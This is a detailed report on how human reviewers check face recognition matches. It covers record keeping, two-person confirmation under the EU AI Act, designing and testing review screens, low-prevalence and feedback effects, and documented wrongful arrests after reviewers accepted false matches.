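| The first and final answers, each with a time | Whether the reviewer changed their mind |
| The time at which each label, score or alert appeared | Which answers the system could have influenced |
| A short reason for the answer | Whether a colleague can find the same feature |
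| The time spent comparing the faces | Whether reviewers are rushing |
| The software version, threshold and similarity score | Which settings produced the error |

Suppose a reviewer answers "probably different" at 10:14, sees the system's result at 10:15 and changes the answer to "probably same" at 10:16. A record of only the final answer would show that the reviewer agreed with the system, but not that the reviewer had reached the opposite conclusion before seeing its result. The software should therefore save later answers without overwriting earlier ones.

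A reviewer may think of a reason only after deciding, so a recorded reason such as "the ears match" does not prove that the ears led to the decision. A colleague can at least check whether the ears are visible. A decision with a short recorded time is worth checking again, because participants in *Peepers & Pixels* answered fastest on the worst images. A long time may only mean that the reviewer left the desk, so the timer should stop when the reviewer is inactive.

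### Averaging separate ratings

Graded answers also let you average several people's ratings. Suppose three reviewers use a scale from −2 (certainly different) to 2 (certainly same) and answer 1, 1 and −2. A majority vote gives "same", but the average is 0, or "unsure". The average reflects the third reviewer's certainty, which may come from noticing a scar that the others overlooked.

Balsdon and colleagues tested averaging on a shorter version of the earlier passport task, with four candidates on each list instead of eight. They asked 114 students to check 80 lists in each of two sessions a week apart. The students compared the candidates one at a time on a five-point scale, then saw all four together and could change their answers.

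The researchers then used a computer to draw random groups from 95 of the students and average their ratings. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect record gives 1, individuals scored 0.873 on average and groups of three scored 0.941. Accuracy stopped rising once groups reached about eight people.

Choosing better reviewers helped too, though less. Students who scored well on face tests in the first session got 77.9% right in the second, compared with 70.5% for everyone. Groups of three drawn from these students scored 0.963, so the gains from selection and averaging can add to each other.

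Some groups did better in both sessions than their members' individual accuracy would predict. This pattern disappeared when the researchers measured sensitivity (d') instead of overall accuracy. They suggest that in a good group, people who say "match" too readily offset others who say it too rarely. If so, an agency may benefit from pairing reviewers with opposite tendencies.

A computer formed these groups by combining the answers of students who never discussed a face or knew that anyone would combine their answers. The experiment did not include working specialists. Averaging three ratings also takes three times as much staff time as using one. An office could save time by asking for extra ratings only when the first reviewer finds a possible match, but then it could not correct the matches that reviewer missed.

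### When both reviewers must agree

How many false matches a second reviewer catches depends on whether the two reviewers make the same errors. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. But if one fifth of the false matches fool everyone and the rest fool no one, both will accept the same 20%, and the second reviewer will catch none that the first missed.

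The cost in missed matches also depends on how far the errors overlap. In the next table, a system reports 900 correct matches and 100 false ones. Each reviewer accepts 20% of the false matches and wrongly rejects 30% of the correct ones, and the agency accepts a match only if both reviewers answer "same". (The rates are invented, but close to those that Edakoth and colleagues measured for the highest-scoring lookalikes.)

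| Who decides | False matches accepted | Correct matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 270 |
| Two reviewers, unrelated errors | 4 | 459 |
| Two reviewers, half of each one's errors on pairs that defeat everyone | 11 | 381 |
| Two reviewers, identical errors | 20 | 270 |

If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, the agency avoids 16 false matches but loses 189 more correct ones, because either reviewer can reject a match. Together they reject 51% of correct matches (1 − 0.70 × 0.70). If their errors are identical, the agency pays for a second reviewer without changing the results. Real pairs of reviewers probably fall between these extremes.

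An agency can reduce the loss by sending disagreements to a third reviewer, whose answer decides. If all three make unrelated errors, about 10 false matches get through and the reviewers reject 194 correct ones. Both figures are lower than with one reviewer, but six more false matches get through than with two. About 410 of the 1,000 pairs would also need a third review. If all the reviewers make identical errors, adding a third changes nothing either.

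### Why reviewers share errors

Two reviewers can make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers, because some lookalikes are harder to tell apart than others. If compression has erased the mole that would distinguish two men, every reviewer who looks at that file will miss it.

The screen can add further shared errors by showing both reviewers a high score or a "same" label, which pushes both towards accepting the match. At the rates Howard and colleagues measured, two people would both accept 3.6% of different-person pairs without a label (0.19 × 0.19) and 6.3% with a "same" label (0.25 × 0.25), even if their errors were otherwise unrelated. Listing the candidates in the same order for both reviewers may have a similar effect if both give the top candidate more attention, as the fingerprint examiners did.

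An agency can therefore show the second reviewer the images in a different order and hide the system's result from both reviewers. A different photograph of the candidate would help more, because it may show something the first one lacks. People with different skills, such as the examiners and super-recognisers whom Towler and colleagues compared, may also make a better pair than two with the same skills.

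Agreement alone is a poor sign that two reviewers are right. Hahn and colleagues found that examiners' ratings agreed with one another more closely than super-recognisers' ratings did, although both groups were highly accurate. People with the same training may agree because both are right or because the same feature misled them both.

### Hiding the first answer from the second reviewer

A second reviewer who sees the first answer can check the reasons for it, and may notice a slip such as a click on the wrong face. But the first answer may also sway the second reviewer's judgment. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, another person's supposed answer swayed people almost as much as a computer's. That experiment is the closest evidence, because none of the studies described here tested a real second reviewer who sees a colleague's answer.

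In a blind review, the second reviewer gets the images without the first reviewer's answer or notes, or the system's result. But if the office sends on only the pairs that the first reviewer called "same", the second reviewer still knows what the first one decided. An office that refers ten "same" answers a day could mix in ten randomly chosen "different" answers. That doubles the work of second review, but it also gives the office a chance to find missed matches.

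The two reviewers can still discuss the case once both have recorded an answer. Noyes and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs of ordinary people did better than individuals, both when they worked together and when researchers combined their separate answers. If the discussion changes an answer, the record should include the original answer, the new one and the reason for the change. Otherwise, a more senior reviewer's view may prevail with no record that the two disagreed.

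### How professional teams performed on masked faces

The examiners and teams in the study by Noyes and colleagues came from 24 countries and had eight weeks to finish the test with their usual tools. In half of the 20 pairs, both images showed the same person. The table gives average results, and the column for correct answers is calculated from the other two.

| Group | Pairs | Correct | Wrong | No support |
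|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Same person | 59.3% | 37.6% | 3.1% |
| Examiners | Same person | 74.1% | 17.7% | 8.2% |
| Teams | Same person | 82.6% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| Public | Different people | 55.7% | 40.6% | 3.7% |
| Examiners | Different people | 75.6% | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Teams | Different people | 76.6% | 10.8% | 12.6% |

Overall, teams got 9.2% of pairs wrong, while examiners working alone got 16.4% wrong. The improvement was reliable only for missed matches. On pairs of different people, the error rate was 15.1% for single examiners and 10.8% for teams, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of that difference came from teams answering "no support" more often, and they correctly rejected hardly any more of these pairs than single examiners did. The experiment therefore supports using teams to catch false matches less strongly than its overall result suggests.

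The study also can't show which way of working together is best, because a team was any group of two or more professionals who followed their agency's normal practice. Some teams may have discussed each face, and others may have combined separate answers. A few may have divided the pairs among themselves, so that a "team" answer was one person's. Agencies that use teams may also employ better examiners. Noyes and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the teams' advantage, because earlier studies had found one among ordinary people too.

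### Averaging a person's rating with an algorithm's

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence for combining people with algorithms. Individual scores ranged from about 50%, which is near guessing, to 100%, according to one researcher's university (UNSW, 2018). Averaging several examiners' ratings raised accuracy and reduced the differences between individuals. But averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings.

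That algorithm dates from 2017, when the best software was about as accurate as the best people. The advantage may not last when the software is much better than the person. A slide from NIST on the same research asks "To fuse or not to fuse?" and marks a region in which the algorithm alone is probably more accurate. In the masked-face study, three of the six algorithms separated all the same-person pairs from the different-person pairs, so a human rating could not have improved their results. (The researchers had chosen pairs that people found hard, which favoured the algorithms.)

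Averaging has a more basic problem when the reviewer's job is to catch the system's false matches. The agency first has to convert the similarity score to the reviewer's scale, which might run from −3 to 3. Suppose a reviewer rates a lookalike pair −2, fairly sure that it shows different people, but the system has reported a match with a converted score of 3. The average is 0.5, so the agency accepts the false match even though the reviewer caught it.

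The system sends the reviewer only pairs with high scores. Averaging people's ratings with the algorithm's scores works better when both rate all the pairs, as in the research. When the reviewer sees only reported matches, the agency should keep the reviewer's answer separate from the algorithm's score. It could also compare the two images using another developer's algorithm, which may make different mistakes.

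### Two-person confirmation under the EU AI Act

European law will require a second person to check the results of some face searches. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers "remote biometric identification" systems, which identify people without their active involvement. According to *Article 14*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, a system must come with measures to ensure that nobody acts on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya cites the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason.

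The rule covers a search that compares a burglar's face from a CCTV still with a database, according to examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics*. The wording reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as an ordinary passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph. The Commission also excludes access control at a stadium entrance, where visitors actively step in front of the camera. Its examples do not show whether the rule covers a licensing office that searches its database with an applicant's own photograph.

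The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the main users of face searches, so whether the requirement applies will often depend on national law.

The requirement has not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for this group of systems. Most systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

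Article 14(5) does not specify whether the second person may see the first answer. "Separately" suggests that each person must make their own comparison, and blind review is the safest way to ensure that. Because both people have to confirm the identification, a disagreement prevents action, which increases missed matches by the amount calculated above.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a less detailed record than the one described earlier. For remote identification, the system must be able to log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The list does not include the reviewers' answers or their order. An agency that kept only this minimum could show that two people had checked a match, but not whether one of them had first answered "different".

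## Testing a review screen

An agency can compare two screens by having its own reviewers judge similar sets of faces on each and counting their errors. It should do this before buying or releasing a new screen, because a sensible design idea may make no difference. Baker and Bindemann (2025), in *Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, compared buttons labelled "same" and "different" with buttons labelled "same" and "proceed to next trial". They expected people to answer "same" more often with the second pair, but found no difference in sensitivity (d'), response bias (c) or speed in three experiments.

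### Setting up the comparison

The test task should match the job. Officers at a passport gate judge single pairs of images that the gate has rejected, so their test should use such pairs. Investigators should get candidate lists of the usual length, with the right person missing from about half of them, and the software should record which face they pick. Time limits, monitors and image quality should also match those at work.

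The test needs same-person pairs and false matches from the agency's own system, since another algorithm may produce different false matches. The agency must know from fingerprints, supervised photography or other reliable records whether each pair shows the same person. If it relies on past reviewers' decisions instead, it will mark a new reviewer wrong for catching an error that they missed.

The staff who will use the screen should take the test. Each should use both screens, because people differ widely in ability. When Baker and Bindemann tested people twice, the two scores correlated at about 0.7 for both d' and c. If different people used each screen, a difference between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of the screen.

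The agency can divide the faces into two sets of similar difficulty and assign reviewers to four groups at random.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old screen, set X | New screen, set Y |
| 2 | New screen, set X | Old screen, set Y |
| 3 | Old screen, set Y | New screen, set X |
| 4 | New screen, set Y | Old screen, set X |

Every face then appears equally often on each screen, nobody sees the same face twice, and practice helps both screens equally. This plan works less well if reviewers pick up a lasting habit from one screen. Someone who has just used a form with questions about ears may keep checking ears after switching to the old screen. In that case, the agency should compare only each reviewer's first session, which requires more reviewers.

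Some participants will not pay attention. Baker and Bindemann included two pairs of identical photographs and two pairs that each showed a man and a woman, and excluded anyone who failed these checks. They also asked participants at the end which buttons they had used. An agency can do the same, but it should set its rules for excluding people before it sees the results.

### Building a set from the system's own errors

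Edakoth and colleagues call their way of choosing difficult pairs Sampling by False Positive Rate Interval. It uses false match rates instead of raw similarity scores, so it can compare algorithms that score on different scales. The steps are:

1. Collect photographs of people whose identities are known. The researchers used 2,290 photographs of 2,087 people.
2. Run the algorithm on pairs of different people and find the thresholds that give false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.
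3. Count each pair of photographs once, remove twins, and keep only the highest-scoring comparison between any two people.
4. Sort the remaining pairs into the three intervals between the thresholds.
5. Take the highest-scoring pairs from each interval (the researchers took three) and check by eye that nobody appears twice. If someone does, use the next pair down.
6. Add same-person pairs taken on different days. The researchers chose the three lowest-scoring ones that still passed the strictest threshold.
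7. Show the pairs in random order, with one same-person pair somewhere in every four.

Taking the highest-scoring pairs gives a rough worst case for each interval. An agency that wants to know how many false matches its reviewers will accept in practice should instead pick pairs at random from each interval. It should also use many more than three pairs per interval and a larger share of same-person pairs.

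A larger set of pairs requires photographs of many more people. The 2,087 people form about 2.2 million different-person pairs, of which about 20, or nine in a million, fall in the highest interval. To find 200 such pairs, an agency would need photographs of about 6,700 people, who form about 22 million pairs.

Most agencies have databases of that size, but the records may contain mistakes. Some of the highest-scoring pairs labelled as different people will be one person enrolled under two names. Someone has to check each pair against other records, or the test will count some correct answers as errors.

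To make candidate lists for the test, the agency can search its database with test photographs and keep the highest-ranked images of other people, as researchers did in the Australian passport study. It will have to write its own test rules because, according to Edakoth and colleagues, the international standards for testing biometric systems (ISO/IEC 19795) do not cover human review.

### What standard face-matching tests measure

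Standard tests measure how well a person matches faces, not how well a screen helps them. The Glasgow Face Matching Test shows pairs of cropped, grey photographs, half of them of the same person. Matching photographs were taken about 15 minutes apart with different cameras, so the person's age, hair and weight hardly change. In *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, Baker, Mondloch and colleagues gave 249 people a 20-pair version of this test and a harder test with everyday photographs from different days.

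| Test | Same-person pairs correct | Different-person pairs correct | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, short version | 79% | 77% | 1.73 |
| Everyday photographs | 68% | 66% | 0.97 |

The Kent test is closer to an identity check than the Glasgow test, because it pairs a student card photograph with a passport-style portrait. But neither test contains the agency's images, its system's errors or a candidate list.

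These tests can help an agency choose reviewers, or check that two groups are equally able before comparing them. But the total score may mislead. In the study by Baker and colleagues, people who did well on same-person pairs did no better than others on different-person pairs in the Glasgow test (a correlation of −0.05), and somewhat worse in the harder test (−0.29). The researchers attribute this to people's stable tendencies to answer "same" or "different". An agency that wants reviewers who catch false matches should therefore look at d' and the score on different-person pairs.

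Researchers also disagree about how well one test can substitute for another. Bobak, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven studies in face identity processing*, say it is unclear whether the common tests are reliable and whether they measure the same ability.

### Reading the results

The results should show separately how reviewers did when the system was right and when it was wrong. If reviewers see only reported matches, the system is right on same-person pairs and wrong on different-person pairs. If they also check reported non-matches, there are four results to give, because the system can be right or wrong about both matches and non-matches.

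The next table gives invented results for an old screen and two possible replacements. The last column assumes that 5% of the matches the system reports are false.

| Screen | False matches accepted | True matches missed | d' | c | Overall accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| New, version A | 10% | 34% | 1.69 | 0.43 | 67% |
| New, version B | 10% | 20% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 80.5% |

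Version B halves the false matches without adding missed matches, but overall accuracy rises by only half a point. Version A also halves the false matches, but sensitivity is practically unchanged, so the drop comes only from reviewers being more reluctant to answer "same".

Before the test, the agency should decide what result would justify the new screen, such as false matches falling by at least five percentage points while missed matches rise by no more than two. Otherwise the agency can easily justify the screen by whichever measure happened to improve.

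Calculating d' for each reviewer requires a correction when someone accepts none of the false matches. Baker and Bindemann counted zero acceptances as half an acceptance, so a reviewer who saw ten false matches would get a rate of 0.5/10, or 5%. Edakoth and colleagues pooled everyone's answers and used bootstrapping, which redraws the data at random many times to see how much the result varies. An agency using this method should redraw both reviewers and face pairs, because another set of faces could give a different result.

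Measuring time and confidence can reveal problems that error rates miss. The median time per case is better than the mean, which a few interrupted cases can distort. The useful measure of confidence is how often reviewers are wrong when they say they are certain. A screen that makes reviewers more certain without changing their accuracy is probably worse, because colleagues will have less reason to question a mistake.

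### Faces from different groups

An average can also hide a problem with one group of faces. Kokje and colleagues ran their algorithm on 200 pairs, half of them Arab faces and half Caucasian. Eleven of its 14 errors were on Arab faces. Nearly all the people in their experiments were White, and people usually find faces from other ethnic groups harder to match. With such a system and such reviewers, most errors would be on the faces the reviewers are least able to check.

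The test should give separate error rates for the main ethnic groups, age groups and sexes in the agency's work. If the sample is large enough, it should also compare how accurately reviewers judge faces from their own ethnic group and faces from others. The false matches should include pairs of people whom the system actually confuses, who may mostly be of the same sex, age and ethnic group.

Copying the population's ethnic mix makes a test realistic but can leave too few faces from small groups. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) used 160 pairs of faces matched to London's population, in which 14% of people are Black. Only 16 of the pairs showed two different people, so at that share about two of the 16 would show Black faces. It is better to include equal numbers from each group and then weight the results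 to match the agency's cases.

### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose that reviewers accept 20% of false matches on the old screen and the agency hopes to lower this to 10%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (80% power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the 5% two-sided test and 0.84 for the 80% power:

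n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.20 − 0.10)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The agency needs about 200 decisions on false matches for each screen, plus decisions on same-person pairs. Smaller differences take far more decisions to detect. Telling 20% from 15% takes about 900 per screen, and detecting a rise in missed matches from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400. Reliable results for each of four ethnic groups would take about four times as many decisions as a single overall result.

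The formula assumes that every decision is independent, as if each came from a new reviewer looking at a new pair. In practice, some pairs fool almost everyone and some reviewers make many mistakes. In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, differences between face pairs accounted for about 28% of the variation in whether people answered correctly, and differences between people for about 7%. (These shares come from the variances in their statistical model, 1.42 for pairs, 0.34 for people and 3.29 for the rest.) If k reviewers judge each pair and each reviewer judges m pairs, the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of roughly:

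1 + (k − 1) × 0.28 + (m − 1) × 0.07

Adding face pairs helps much more than adding reviewers. If 20 reviewers all judge the same ten false matches, the factor is 1 + 5.32 + 0.63, or about 7, so their 200 decisions provide only as much information as about 29 independent ones. If each reviewer judges ten pairs but only two reviewers see any one pair, the factor is about 1.9. The agency then needs about 380 decisions per screen, for example from 38 reviewers who share 190 pairs.

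These figures are conservative because part of the variation cancels out when both screens are tested with the same reviewers and faces, and because the model's shares somewhat overstate how closely yes-or-no answers agree. A small trial with the agency's own staff would give better values.

### Why people miss rare false matches

False matches may be very rare in daily work, even if they make up half of the cases in a test. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, showed people pairs of photographs taken on average a year and a half apart. According to Mueller and colleagues, people missed nearly half of the mismatches when these made up 10% of pairs, and about a quarter when they made up 50%, though Medical Xpress (2014) reports the second figure as about 20%. People still missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, even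 if they could correct an answer, had to say how certain they were, or could take a second look.

There are two common explanations for why reviewers miss impostors when impostors are rare. After seeing many genuine matches, reviewers may stop looking too soon, or they may notice a difference and dismiss it because nearly everyone so far has been genuine. Dismissing a difference is partly reasonable, because if only one case in 1,000 is false, a slightly different nose is far more likely to be due to the camera than to an impostor. But a reviewer who always reasons this way will accept most impostors.

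Later experiments agree more on response bias than on accuracy. Baker and Bindemann told 208 people that either 50% or 80% of the pairs would be matches. Those who expected 80% were much more willing to answer "same", but their sensitivity did not change. Kokje and colleagues showed 78 people an algorithm's labels with 50%, 10% or 5% mismatches. They found no reliable effect on accuracy, but people again leaned towards "same" when mismatches were rare. Their result is weak evidence about catching mismatches, because the 10% condition contained only four mismatches and the 5% condition only two. A shift towards "same" with unchanged sensitivity means that people accept more false matches, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

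Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell found no harm when only one pair in 50 was a mismatch. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) question that result because of the faces used. The two faces in the critical mismatch at the end looked more alike than those in the earlier mismatches (a similarity rating of 0.56, compared with 0.20). People who had seen many mismatches had therefore got used to obvious ones, so they too may have missed the harder one.

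Weatherford and colleagues also found that feedback can make the problem worse. In two experiments, 168 students compared pairs of photographs taken at least six months or a year apart, and 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs were mismatches. The share of mismatches changed accuracy only among students who were told whether their answers were right. Feedback seems to have taught them which answer was usually correct. The evidence is limited, with only about nine students for each combination of feedback and mismatch rate, but it matters because reviewers get similar feedback at work. They can discover that they wrongly stopped a traveller when the traveller produces another document, but they seldom learn that they let an impostor through.

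Experience may not keep reviewers from missing rare mismatches. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect with fingerprints, where people more often declare a false match when most pairs match.

A balanced test is still the quickest way to compare two screens. Its error rates are not a reliable forecast for daily work, where reviewers will probably accept a larger share of the false matches they see.

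### Fatigue and time pressure

*Understanding face matching* reports that long sessions, time pressure and lost sleep all make people worse at spotting different-person pairs. In long sessions, accuracy on same-person pairs stays fairly stable. If nearly all of an agency's cases are genuine, a tired team could therefore miss impostors while its overall accuracy looks normal. The evidence on time pressure is less consistent, since the Adelaide thesis found no reliable effect on overall accuracy.

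Most people finished the test by Edakoth and colleagues within ten minutes, which is too short to show how reviewers perform at the end of a shift. A screen that works well for ten minutes may tire people over several hours, for example if it requires many clicks. An agency should run at least part of its test for as long as reviewers normally work without a break, then compare results from the beginning and end of that period. It can also test different break times and daily workloads.

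### Inserting test cases into daily work

An agency cannot tell from live results alone whether a screen keeps working. If one case in 1,000 is a false match, reviewers have to handle 200,000 cases to see 200 false matches. Ten reviewers who each handle 60 cases a day would need 333 working days. Even then, the agency would not know which 200 were false, because it rarely finds out about the false matches its reviewers accepted.

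The agency can instead insert cases to which it knows the answer. If one case in 50 is a known false match, the same ten reviewers will judge 200 of them in about 17 working days. With 200 decisions and a false-match rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, or more if faces or reviewers repeat. The agency should also insert known same-person pairs, so that it can measure missed matches. (Here the whole case is a test, unlike a real candidate list with known-innocent faces added.)

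Inserted test cases measure reviewers' performance, but they also change the work. In this example, they raise false matches from 0.1% of cases to about 2%, which may make reviewers more alert to them. If reviewers can't tell test cases from real ones, they should also be more alert on real cases. But they may also answer "different" more often and miss more true matches. No experiment described here tested inserted cases in face review, so an agency should introduce them gradually and monitor both kinds of error.

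Nobody must be able to act on a test case. The software should keep the answer away from investigators, watchlists and personal files, and reveal that the case is a test as soon as a reviewer tries to use it outside the review screen. It should also keep test cases out of the agency's operational statistics. This method is unsuitable for live street alerts, because an officer could stop a passer-by before the software revealed the test. Drills with volunteers are a safer way to test those alerts.

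Test images have to look like ordinary work. A sharp studio portrait among blurred CCTV stills would reveal the test, as would a missing date or an unusual file name. The best test cases are verified false matches from the agency's own system, provided the agency has permission or another legal basis to use the photographs. Reviewers may remember a striking pair and tell colleagues about it, so the agency needs a steady supply of new pairs.

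Feedback needs care because of Weatherford and colleagues' results. Telling reviewers each time they correctly answer "same" would mostly remind them that "same" is usually right. The agency could instead collect each week's test cases and discuss them in a separate session with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. The session would show which features distinguished the lookalikes. This has not been tested, but it gives reviewers a chance to learn from false matches they would otherwise never hear about.

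One reviewer's results are too uncertain to use for discipline or promotion until they cover many cases. If a reviewer accepts three of ten false matches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Combined results are more useful because the agency can use them to compare screens, shifts and workloads, and to retest the screen whenever it changes the algorithm or the threshold.

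## Human review in police, border and retail use

Police forces that use face recognition usually say that a person checks each match before anyone acts on it. They publish much less about what these reviewers see, how long they take or how often they are wrong. Audits and court records provide some of this information, though the court records mostly concern checks that failed.

### Searches of stored photographs

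British police have been able to search custody photographs on the Police National Database since 2013. UK forces now request more than 300,000 searches of stored images a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. According to the British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a specially trained operator looks at the results and passes a confirmed match to the investigating officer, who reviews it again along with the other evidence.

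The officer receives only matches that the operator has already accepted, so the second check is not blind. The two checks therefore probably catch fewer errors than two independent comparisons would.

Review screens normally seem to show candidates in rank order. NEC's *Unlocking the past*, a sales page, describes a ranked list of candidates that an officer then judges. Reviewers can also receive scores and personal details. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit, describes two searches involving the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida. In one, a sergeant reported the result to another police force as a "93% match". In the other, in 2015, an analyst sent officers the candidate's criminal history with his photograph. This kind of detail changed people's choices in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

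Agencies rarely publish how long a reviewer spends on a comparison. NEC cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took minutes instead of about fourteen days, but those times cover the whole identification and don't measure accuracy.

Officers may also change the probe image before the search. In Cheshire, they choose frames from CCTV footage, crop them and sometimes enhance them, according to the College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime*. The campaign group Liberty reports in *Facial Recognition* that some forces have also searched with photofits, which are pictures of a suspect built from a witness's description. A reviewer who compares a photofit with a custody photograph has no original image to check, so even a close resemblance shows only that the candidate looks like the witness's memory of the culprit.

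Almost 98% of Scottish searches produce no match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. At most about 2% can therefore end in a false match, far fewer than in experiments where people picked a stranger from half or more of the lists that left out the right person. Some of the Scottish searches may have returned no candidates, which would have left reviewers nothing to reject. False matches could still be a large share of the leads. If 1,000 searches produced 20 leads and five pointed to the wrong person, false matches would make up a quarter of the leads but only 0.5% of the searches.

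### Alerts at ports, in streets and on private premises

Ports can use live cameras as well as passport gates. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a set of British government figures, covers Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales. Over three days, one camera recorded 2,038 faces from ten sailings, and the system compared them with a watchlist of 1,942 people.

The system raised no alerts among 2,038 faces, so officers had nothing to review. The false alert rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/2,038, or about 15 in every 10,000 passengers. The figures also can't show whether the system missed anyone, because nobody knows whether a person on the watchlist walked past. The published table usefully has separate columns for incorrect alerts and the interventions that followed them. At a busier site, the difference between the two would show how many false matches officers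 caught.

Officers on the street can ask for proof of identity, though they might not do so at once. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) describes how London police stopped Shaun Thompson in February 2024 after a live alert matched him to his brother, who was wanted for a serious assault. Officers held Thompson for 30 minutes and tried to take his fingerprints, then let him go when he showed them pictures of his passport on his phone. Brothers can be very hard to tell apart on any screen, so asking for identification early would probably have helped more than a better display.

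Even an identity card may not persuade an officer who trusts the system. In 2023, software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises, reportedly with 100% certainty. Killinger had a Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's, but a police officer arrested him. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's licensing department. The officer later testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that he had none.

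Shops that use live alerts rely on their own staff to check them. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against one of them, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, in December 2023. According to the commission's complaint, Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches, partly because of poor images, and staff without proper training followed, searched or accused customers. The order bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *AI facial recognition wrongly flags a software engineer and midwife as criminals* that police in Essex, England, arrested a pregnant midwife after a shop's system wrongly identified her as a shoplifter.

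### A "93% match" from a photograph of a screen

The best-documented recent case involves Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. The following account comes from Dillon's side of the lawsuit, and the defendants may dispute parts of it.

An officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's CCTV footage. The face in these photographs was small, turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the suspect to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used them for a face search. The ACLU believes that O'Connell sent the photographs of the screen, although police had access to the original video.

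The sergeant told O'Connell that the search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. He apparently did not mention how many candidates the search had returned, what scores the others had, or that the probe image was poor. He also did not have a colleague check the result.

O'Connell then compared the images himself. He phoned Dillon the same day and, as Dillon remembers it, said he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell did not record the call or check the footage for the scar.

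In January 2024, police showed the restaurant's manager Dillon's photograph with five others. She had seen the suspect several times as a regular customer but had not seen him approach the child. She picked Dillon and said she was 100% sure. O'Connell also had an analyst check whether roadside cameras had recorded Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county around the date of the crime, and they had not. O'Connell's application for an arrest warrant included the 93% figure and the manager's choice but left out the vehicle search, Dillon's denial and the fact that the suspect was a regular customer. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

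### Two more arrests after a person had looked

Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, was already in the British police database because of a mistaken arrest in 2021. In January 2026, officers arrested him for a burglary 100 miles away after a search matched him to CCTV footage. Thames Valley Police said that officers had made their own visual assessment after the match.

Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no beard, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*. The database photograph was more than four years old by then and may have looked more like the burglar than Choudhury does now. The officers at his door held him for nearly ten hours, although they could see his current face and so may have had better evidence than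 the reviewer.

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent almost six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which summarises her lawsuit, police searched with the photograph from a fake identity card instead of an image from the CCTV footage. Even if the photograph was sharp, this is a serious weakness, because a thief may carry a card with someone else's picture. The search could then correctly identify the person on the card and still lead police to the wrong suspect.

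Two police forces in North Dakota saw the same match to Lipps but had different requirements for acting on it. West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while a detective in neighbouring Fargo used it to get an arrest warrant. Lipps has a neck tattoo that the woman in the CCTV footage lacked. Cropping photographs tightly around the face would hide a tattoo like this, so review screens should leave the neck visible.

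### Errors of review and errors of investigation

A better screen might have prevented some of these failures, but not all of them.

| Person arrested | What a better screen might have changed | What only a better investigation could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon | Refused or warned about the poor probe; withheld the "93%"; passed on the whole candidate list | Checking the scar and the distance; giving the judge the evidence in his favour |
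| Choudhury | Hidden the match until the officer had compared the faces; asked for the differences | Comparing the man at the door with the footage; checking his alibi |
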